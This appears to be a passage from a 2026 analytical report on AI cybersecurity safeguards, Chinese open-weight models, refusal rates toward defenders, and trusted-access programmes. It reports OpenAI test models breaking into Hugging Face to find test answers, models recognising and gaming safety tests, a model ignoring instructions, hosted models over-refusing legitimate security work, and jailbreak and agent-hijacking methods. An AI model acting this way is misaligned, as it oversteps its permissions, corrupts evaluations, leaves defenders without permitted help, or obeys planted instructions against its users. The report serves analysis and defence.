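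Anthropic described the bypass that led to the export order as minor. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result because the order was keeping its best models off the market. If the finding is correct, blocking the request on Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker, who could use another model instead.

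Anthropic still blocked the technique. Since 1 July, Fable 5 has had a new classifier that stops it in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When it flags a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. A programmer with an ordinary bug may get only a slightly weaker answer, but a security researcher is worse off because the public version of Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards.

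Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to discover. This would improve on success rates, which give the same weight to a jailbreak that unlocks a routine debugging task as to one that unlocks a working attack on a power grid. But the scale would not measure how much the restrictions hinder legitimate users. Anthropic gave no figure for how often the new classifier flags harmless code, so customers cannot tell whether the added protection justifies the disruption.

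### The two error rates

A filter can fail by letting through a malicious request or by blocking a legitimate one. Making it stricter usually reduces the first error and increases the second. Because most users are honest, a small rise in the share of legitimate requests blocked can affect many people.

In a hypothetical example, a provider receives 100,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A loose filter blocks 90% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones. A strict filter blocks 99% and 20%, respectively.

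| | Loose filter | Strict filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests blocked | 900 | 990 | +90 |
| Malicious requests answered | 100 | 10 | −90 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 1,980 | 19,800 | +17,820 |
| Malicious share of everything blocked | 31% | 5% | |

The strict filter stops 90 more malicious requests but blocks 17,820 more legitimate ones, or 198 for each extra malicious request stopped. It is worth using if answering one malicious request does more than 198 times as much harm as blocking one legitimate request. That may well be true when the request is for help attacking a hospital's network, but it seems unlikely when the request is for help finding a bug that a dozen other models can find.

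The ratio depends heavily on how common attackers are. If p is the share of requests that are malicious, the number of extra legitimate requests blocked for each extra malicious one is

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.99 − 0.90) × (1 − p) / p = 2(1 − p) / p

This is 198 at p = 1%, 18 at p = 10%, and 1,998 at p = 0.1%. The same filter can therefore be sensible for anonymous accounts but wasteful for vetted security companies, which is the basic argument for trusted access.

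Counting requests also makes the strict filter look worse than it is, because attackers can try again. If each rewording had an independent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get past the loose filter at least once about 65% of the time and the strict one about 10% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a jailbreak that works once may keep working. But the provider can close an account that triggers the filter repeatedly, and a strict filter gives it more chances to do so before an attempt succeeds.

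The trade-off also appears in real tests. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied 11 jailbreak defences to six small open-weight models. They used XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Without a defence, Google's Gemma 2 answered 11% of the unsafe prompts. With Self-Defend, a defence in which the model reflects on a request before answering, it answered none of them but also refused more than half of the safe ones. The safe prompts are designed to provoke mistakes, so this is close to a worst case. The defences refused ordinary questions from real users less often.

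A defence that worked on one model could also make another less safe. PriorityGoal reduced the share of unsafe prompts answered by a DeepSeek model from 18% to 7.5%, but raised the share answered by a Llama model from 7.5% to 26%. All six models date from 2024 and are far weaker than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But a company that adds a filter to a downloaded model should test the two together, including on requests from its own employees.

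### Tests of malicious requests

Most of the public figures on restrictions in Chinese models come from CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center has been renamed, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its tests. Its duties include helping to secure American dominance of international standards, and the Commerce Secretary presented its DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI finds Chinese models falling further behind, while independent measurements show a roughly constant gap. Still, CAISI describes its methods in detail and has published results favorable to Chinese developers,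 so its test figures deserve more trust than the statements that accompany them.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. These rates don't measure how often the models answer malicious requests made without a jailbreak, or how often they refuse legitimate ones. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so the test also excluded any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

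Results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, were much less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. Testers sent the requests as written, and then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who used one could get less useful help. With only 30 requests, a single changed answer moves the result by more than three percentage points.

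However, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI tested it as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, which could run to 300 messages, the agent receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The tasks did not state an openly malicious purpose, and CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when no such purpose is stated.

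GLM-5.2's refusals thus seem to depend largely on what users say they intend. Defenders can get help by describing their work honestly, but the refusals stop only attackers who reveal their intent. Anthropic's classifiers depend more on the task itself, so they are harder to evade by lying but block more defenders.

A model that never refuses may still be less useful than one that does. Across all of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 completed 21% of the possible steps toward a full exploit, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. But CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. The versions on public sale have them switched on, so ordinary customers may not be able to get the same performance.

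GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models but fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would look more dangerous than it was.

In all these safeguard tests, CAISI used the public versions of the American models, including their classifiers, and ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding classifiers. That is a fair comparison for a company choosing between a hosted American model and downloaded Chinese weights. It cannot show which developer trained its model to refuse more reliably, because only the American models had classifiers as well as trained refusals. It also doesn't cover Z.ai's hosted service, which may have filters. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place,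 so its results understate what someone could do after removing them.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), an independent audit, compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, where a filter was active, with the official weights run on another company's machines without a filter. The model reasoned before answering only on Moonshot's service, so a difference between the two could come from the filter or from the reasoning.

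The larger omission in CAISI's work is the rate of false refusals. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 includes no set of plainly legitimate security requests, so it cannot measure how often any of the models refuses honest work. CAISI's reports discuss the dangers of Chinese models at length but don't help a company judge whether switching to one would reduce false refusals.

Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to prevent offensive work in the British and American tests, so GLM-5.2's pattern seems to be common among the strongest Chinese models. The security firm Irregular reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Ignoring its operator's instructions also makes a model less restricted, but in a way that no buyer wants.

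Within a few months, Chinese models also went from almost never recognizing that they were being tested to doing so nearly as often as American models, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. This could distort results in either direction, since a model might refuse because it has detected a safety test, or comply because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt.

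### Tests of agent hijacking

CAISI also measures whether outsiders can take control of an agent. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, an employee might ask an agent to summarise the day's messages, one of which contains an instruction to forward the employee's login codes to a stranger. The agent should only summarise that instruction, but a poorly protected agent may follow it.

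A model's resistance to instructions in the content it reads has little to do with how permissive it is toward its user. A company could reasonably want an agent that never refuses its security team's requests but ignores every instruction in an incoming email. A ranking of models from restricted to unrestricted can't represent that combination.

In 2025, agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's R1 tried to send two-factor authentication codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. In another set of tests, DeepSeek's V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according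 to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

GLM-5.2 did far better nine months later. CAISI tested it in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers combined four malicious tasks with three hiding places. For each combination, they used a separate set of examples to choose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, as a real attacker would practise beforehand. None of the attacks worked.

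CAISI then used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test is more informative than one using public attacks, because a developer can train a model to resist those. However, it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, and CAISI repeated the search only five times per model. The evidence supports a warning about DeepSeek's 2025 models, but not the claim that Chinese models in general are easy to hijack.

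Neither test includes the precautions a company can take around the model, such as requiring a person to approve outgoing mail. These precautions matter for American models too, because a 4% failure rate would be alarming in an agent that reads thousands of emails a day.

### Political censorship

Chinese rules issued in 2023 require companies that offer generative AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A developer can comply by adding filters to its service, training the model to avoid such content, or both.

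*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents a restriction on DeepSeek's hosted service. In early 2025, the researchers asked the R1 model, in Chinese, to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics as social issues in China. A second set of prompts, used for comparison, left out the reference to China. For some of the sensitive topics, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

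A user who gets an error message at least knows that something is missing. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that the later R1-0528 tended to answer sensitive questions about China with standard government wording. Readers who do not know the subject may mistake such answers for neutral summaries, so for a newspaper or a public information service these answers are a more serious problem than refusals.

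CAISI has found the same tendency in downloaded weights, where the developer's service filters cannot be the cause. It put 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations to the DeepSeek models. In one set of results, V3.1 agreed with misleading Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, Ticong reports, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI later reported that, on a larger set of questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that tests a Chinese model only in English will therefore miss much of the problem. Because the questions changed, these figures do not show that Kimi was more censored than V3.1.

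*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models to find out what triggers political refusals. It kept each request the same and changed only whether it was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, a difference that general caution about politics would not explain.

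In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request involved expressing an opinion or organising people, and whether it supported or opposed the government. The models refused requests for help with organising more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused some criticism unrelated to organising. One possible reason is that developers risk punishment for allowing too much but little for blocking too much.

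The experiments cannot prove that Chinese regulation caused these patterns, because Chinese and American models also differ in their training data and their developers' other choices. The cause matters less to a buyer than whether the pattern is in the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of a model's training from those of the filters around it, but they found the difference between China and other settings in open-weight models too. The models that refused most were not the hardest to bypass by rewording requests.

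Removing the censorship altogether seems to be more difficult. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them. Owners can easily strip out safety refusals because refusing is a fairly uniform behaviour, whereas a slanted account of history may be spread across much of what the model learned. An insurer that uses the model to summarise claims may never notice the remaining slant, but a ministry that offers the public a chatbot based on the same weights probably will.

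Less evidence on this is available for newer models. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains no test of political content. In August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing such results. Khanna (2026) asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. CAISI's figures for Kimi K2 Thinking date from late 2025, and Moonshot has since released K2.7, K3 and K3.1 Pro.

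## Why security teams want models that will not refuse them

Security teams have a reason to seek out Chinese models despite the models' political censorship. Someone investigating a break-in has to read the intruder's commands, take apart malicious programs and sometimes run an exploit to check that a fix works. A person planning a break-in would show a model much the same material, so a hosted model that errs on the side of refusing will often refuse the investigator.

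### The investigation at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face's monitoring tools, which use language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done from the more than 17,000 logged events it had left.

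Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that staff needed a timeline, a list of traces to look for on other machines, a list of the passwords and access keys the intruder had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoys. The company did not yet know who was responsible when it published this. Rob T. Lee, a former research chief at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, helped write a later post-mortem. He adds that the attacking models had filled the logs with their own commentary and with test code that looked like malware. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because staff could not tell the test code from real malware.

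The staff first sent the logs to hosted frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The refusals were probably not a malfunction, because Fable 5 has a deliberately wide safety margin.

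Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. This worked partly because no provider's classifier could block the staff's requests. It probably also helped that GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a user states a malicious purpose, as CAISI's tests suggested, and investigators don't have one. Hugging Face did not mention changing the model's weights.

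Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, on the company's systems. With a hosted model, Hugging Face would have sent the logs to an outside provider while it was still finding out which keys had leaked. A company can make stolen keys useless by replacing them, as Hugging Face did, but it has to investigate first to learn which ones to replace.

GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so at one byte per weight it occupies about 750 gigabytes of memory. Running it requires a server with around eight high-end processors. Hugging Face evidently had one available, but most small hospitals do not.

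Critics quickly used the case to argue against American safeguards. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said the safeguards had impaired defence and made American companies less competitive. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that nobody in the middle of an incident can risk using tools that refuse to examine malicious code or flag the user's account. Delangue's business depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. But the company took a more moderate position in its own disclosure, calling the experience a gap to plan for and adding, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

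Headlines also overstated what the case shows about China. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself. It did not report trying an American or European open-weight model, so nobody knows whether one would have worked as well.

### A larger sample from a student competition

The best available figures on how often hosted models refuse defenders come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They analysed 2,390 exchanges between students and language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, because the organisers had authorised the exercise.

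The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. Refusals here include answers that told the student to consult a professional and answers too vague to act on.

The models refused most often on some of the most useful tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off a system's weaknesses), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9% about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about log analysis, the task Hugging Face was attempting. Hugging Face's experience may have differed because its logs contained more live attack code than the students' logs, or because newer safeguards are stricter.

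Prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but judging by the percentages, they compared about 120 prompts with about 2,270 others, not pairs that differed in one word. Students who write "payload" are probably also asking for more dangerous things.

A further analysis supports that reading. Researchers trained simple programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused and one answered request, a program that used the overall meaning of the text picked the refused one 83% of the time. A program that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of authority did so 57% of the time, not much better than chance. The models seem to refuse requests whose overall meaning resembles that of harmful ones, so defenders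 will not gain much by just avoiding certain words.

Surprisingly, the models refused students more often when they said that they were on the defending team or that the competition had authorised their work (21.8% of the time) than when they said neither (11.6%). The paper suggests that the models have learned to associate such statements with jailbreaks, since attackers often claim to be security researchers. Or a justification may simply mark the request as sensitive.

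Refused prompts were also rerun without their claims of authority, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But a model's answers vary between attempts, and some of these prompts might have succeeded on a second try without any rewording. Only about one prompt in twenty contained a claim of authority, so the drop amounts to roughly ten fewer refusals. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authority, appears to be based on about ten prompts.

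The labels are also uncertain because the study identified refusals, attack vocabulary and claims of authority by searching for set words and phrases, with some human checking of the refusals. The 291 refusals in 2,390 exchanges also suggest that each request went to only one model. If so, part of the difference between Claude and Llama may come from differences in what students asked each model.

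The three models in the study all date from 2024, and the only open-weight one was American. The study therefore provides some evidence that open-weight models refuse defenders less often, but no evidence that Chinese models refuse them less often.

### Refusals by the models of 2026

Hosted models now rely much more on separate classifiers than they did in 2024, so the old rates could be too high or too low for current products. The evidence for 2026 consists of incidents and admissions. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, an open letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from the writer's team. In one case, Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan the team's own software, OpenWorker, for weaknesses.

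When Anthropic released Fable 5, it acknowledged that the model's safeguards might divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October, Anthropic still warned on the help page for its *Cyber Verification Program* that classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis and exploit testing.

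These accounts show that the problem persisted after the 2024 models, but they don't include a refusal rate. A company choosing a model could get a more useful figure than any published one by sending each candidate the requests its security staff made during past incidents.

### The asymmetry argument

Hugging Face called its experience "the asymmetry problem". Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, makes the general case in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). If safeguards restrict legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models, he argues, defenders end up at a disadvantage. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

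1. Attackers ignore usage policies and can find models that will help them.
2. Defenders have to work with the same material as attackers.
3. Safeguards cannot tell the two groups apart.
4. Therefore safeguards hold back defenders more than attackers.

All three premises contain a good deal of truth, but each is weaker than it first looks.

Usage policies don't deter criminals, and attackers already have models good enough for some attacks. Forlini notes that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it described as the first fully autonomous ransomware attack.

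But safeguards limit how capable a model an attacker can use, even if the attacker is unwilling to obey rules. In October, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, by Barry's measure. If a hosted model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can use GLM-5.2 instead, but CAISI found it much weaker than the best American models at building exploits.

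AsiaOne reports that in recent AI-assisted breaches, attackers got models to help by presenting their requests as legitimate defence. These cases show that safeguards can be bypassed, and they explain why providers hesitate to relax them for anyone who claims to be a defender.

The Hugging Face break-in is a poor example of the premise. In its disclosure, Hugging Face supposed that the attacker had used either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) revealed that the attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that its public products use, to measure the most the models could do. The attack showed what frontier models could do without their usual safeguards, so it gives little reason to think the safeguards are useless.

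**What defenders need.** Investigators, malware analysts and penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission, have to work with dangerous material, but many other security staff do not. Anthropic's ordinary models are meant to review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts, and OpenAI lists secure code review, patching and planning for likely threats among the uses of its standard access. The refused scan of OpenWorker suggests that ordinary models sometimes refuse work the companies say is allowed.

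Defenders also often need less capability than attackers. Reconstructing a timeline from logs requires a model that can read attack code, whereas breaking into a well-defended network may require one that can find an unknown flaw. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack even though the model is weaker at building exploits. Defenders may therefore lose less than attackers by falling back on an open-weight model. Penetration testers are an exception, because they have to imitate the best attackers and want the best model for the same reasons.

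Not every defender needs to prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a user who can write prompts can steer the model toward an attack. A user who receives only a suggested patch or an alert has far fewer ways to misuse it. Since August, business customers of Claude Security have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code, list flaws and suggest repairs, but they cannot prompt the model themselves. This works very well for routine scanning but badly in an emergency, because an investigator's next question depends on the last answer and no product designer can foresee it.

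A provider that has only the text of a request usually cannot tell a defender from an attacker. The same log might come from the victim or from an intruder who wants to know what evidence remains. Anyone can claim to be authorized, so the claim proves nothing, and it is reasonable for a model to give it no weight. But a model that refuses more often when users make the claim, as the 2024 models seemed to, penalizes those who are telling the truth. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards both strong and precise enough for its most capable models.

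But a provider can look beyond the text and check who the user is, whom they work for and whether they have permission to test a system. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told AsiaOne that the companies should replace a single refusal layer for everyone with "controlled capability allocation", meaning different safeguards for different users. Trusted access does this, and it permits a looser filter for vetted groups, where attackers are rare.

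Even if its premises are fully true, the asymmetry argument also depends on what each side can use instead. A refusal harms an attacker or a defender only to the extent that their next-best tool is worse, slower or more expensive. An attacker can prepare for weeks, choose a model in advance and rent it from any host, and does not need to protect the victim's data. A defender may discover the refusal in the first hours of a break-in and then need a model that runs on the company's own machines. The argument is therefore strongest on preparation. Trusted access solves this problem only if defenders can get it before they need it, or very soon after.

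### How OpenAI and Anthropic vet defenders

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* began as a programme that checked users' identities and then relaxed some safeguards for them. Members still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and in August split it into two tiers, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives most defenders general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for tasks such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI trained specifically for advanced security work.

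OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form requires applicants to identify their organisation, state whether they work for a government or on its behalf, and explain how they will use the model. OpenAI may ask for more information before or after it grants access. The form acknowledges that these checks will not prevent all misuse. As a further deterrent, OpenAI's terms require members to cover claims against the company that result from anyone using their login in breach of the terms, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. Governments that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt.

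Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to a short list of organisations instead of taking open applications. *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, included companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic wanted members to repair important software before attackers had anything comparable. Axios reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and in early June Anthropic expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

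The separate Cyber Verification Program took applications from ordinary customers. At the time of the Hugging Face break-in, it covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable or Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page as of early December.

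| Tier | Work it is for | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

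All three tiers include Mythos models. An individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. It must also declare that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. These rules exist because a criminal who steals a vetted user's login can use the same model. Anthropic is tightening the rules on 15 December.

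Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence of offensive work. An established testing firm can use a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller firm without such a record needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. These requirements seem reasonable for a tool that writes exploits, and an honest firm could plausibly meet each one. But the rules for smaller firms exclude good testers whose businesses are less than a year old.

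Approval doesn't end refusals either. Anthropic warns that members may still have permitted work blocked while it refines the safeguards.

### Who is left out

Defense Access covers most of the work that models refused in the Scale AI study, and an individual researcher with a paid account can apply for it. The objection raised in June, that only large companies had access to the best models, is now weaker. The remaining gaps affect particular kinds of organisation.

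Security firms that work for clients need a second approval from Anthropic for each service they sell. With that approval, a firm's own staff may use Claude on a customer's systems and hand over a finished report, but the firm may not yet sell a product in which customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI likewise tells members not to use Daybreak in applications for customers. A company that builds security tools on open-weight models faces no such rule unless the model's licence imposes one.

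By default, Anthropic also requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. A bank with strict rules about customer files, or an investigator whose log is full of live passwords, may be unable to agree. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud storage they control. For now, retention removes one of the two benefits that Hugging Face got from GLM-5.2.

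Nationality and politics matter too. According to the October version of Anthropic's help page, the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risks that somebody could divert the model's abilities elsewhere or that a government could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious toward organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A police cybercrime unit in a country that Anthropic distrusts could therefore be refused even if its purpose is honest.

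Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for Specialized Access. A European company that tests the defences of power grids would therefore need a foreign government's involvement before it could use the strongest version of the model at home. Anthropic says that most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, so few organisations are in this position. For those that are, trusted access brings back the dependence that sovereign AI is meant to avoid.

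Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Vetting does not protect members from an order like the one in June, which took Mythos 5 away from trusted partners and everyone else.

### Access in an emergency

Anthropic's target of two days is quick for a review of an applicant's identity and work, and down from seven business days in October, but an intrusion can be over sooner. According to DeepLearning.AI, the models broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and the company shut them out two days later. SANS says the intrusion lasted about four days. Even under today's target, if Hugging Face had applied when it first noticed the attack, it might not have received an answer until after the intrusion had ended.

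Approved companies may still have to wait for access. In larger organisations, an administrator has to switch it on for particular teams, and Mythos models on other companies' clouds become available about five business days after approval. These delays matter a great deal to a company that applies while under attack, though not much to one that enrolled in spring.

Hugging Face could have enrolled in a trusted-access programme earlier. Anthropic's might have got its requests to Opus through, but the programme did not cover Fable, and Hugging Face would have had to accept data retention. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its own programme only after the break-in. That helps the company with its next incident, but the firm that runs the world's main library of AI models did not have trusted access when the break-in happened.

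Lee concludes in his SANS article that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face likewise advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they can run themselves before an incident happens. This is good advice for organisations with the staff and hardware to follow it. Such a model is worth having even if the team never meets a refusal, because nobody can withdraw it and it works when the internet connection is down. But vetting it takes work, because foreign weights might contain hidden flaws and the team has to learn where the model makes mistakes. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 for the first time during an attack will not have time to do this. Hugging Face could switch models in the middle of an incident partly because handling models is its business.

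The two approaches work well together. A large company can enrol its security staff with one or two providers, use the stronger hosted models for planned work such as finding flaws, and keep an open-weight model ready for logs that must stay in-house or requests that the hosted models refuse. The open-weight model need not be Chinese. In December 2026 the company could test Amazon's Ergo or Mistral's Large 4 alongside GLM-5.3. Mistral's refusal rate for Large 4 covers only malicious requests, so the team would have to test how often the model refuses honest ones.

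Small hospitals, schools and water companies will rarely manage either half of the plan. OpenAI and Anthropic are working through intermediaries to reach them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* describes a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information and security services with American public bodies, and more than 35 products and services from partner companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a related scheme in which only the approved security firm, not its customer, has access to the model. A hospital that already pays a security firm may therefore benefit from a frontier model without applying for anything. It will depend on that firm's standing with OpenAI, but a hospital without security staff already relies on the firm for nearly all its other security needs.

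Refusals may not be the main obstacle for such organisations. In October Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing's members had found many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Finding flaws had become easier than ever. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* quotes outside experts who also considered repair the bottleneck. A water company with one overworked technician and 300 known flaws would gain little from a model that finds more without refusing.

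## Commercial reasons for choosing foreign open-weight models

Most companies that use Chinese models do so for routine work such as answering customers, summarising phone calls and writing code. Price is usually their main reason. The best-documented cases are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three gave documents and briefings to the House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) for an investigation that ran from April to November 2026.

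### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere run

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, as Constantin reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (2026). The models run on a service provider's machines in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, gave the best-known explanation for the choice when he called Qwen "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee trace this remark to a Bloomberg article of October 2025 in their letter to Chesky.

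DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families in real use, counting every family that had cost at least $5,000 to run. Its total spending on them could therefore be as low as $125,000, so the count shows that its engineers try many models, but not that the company depends heavily on them. DoorDash said that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, and that it could move most of the other uses to different models almost immediately.

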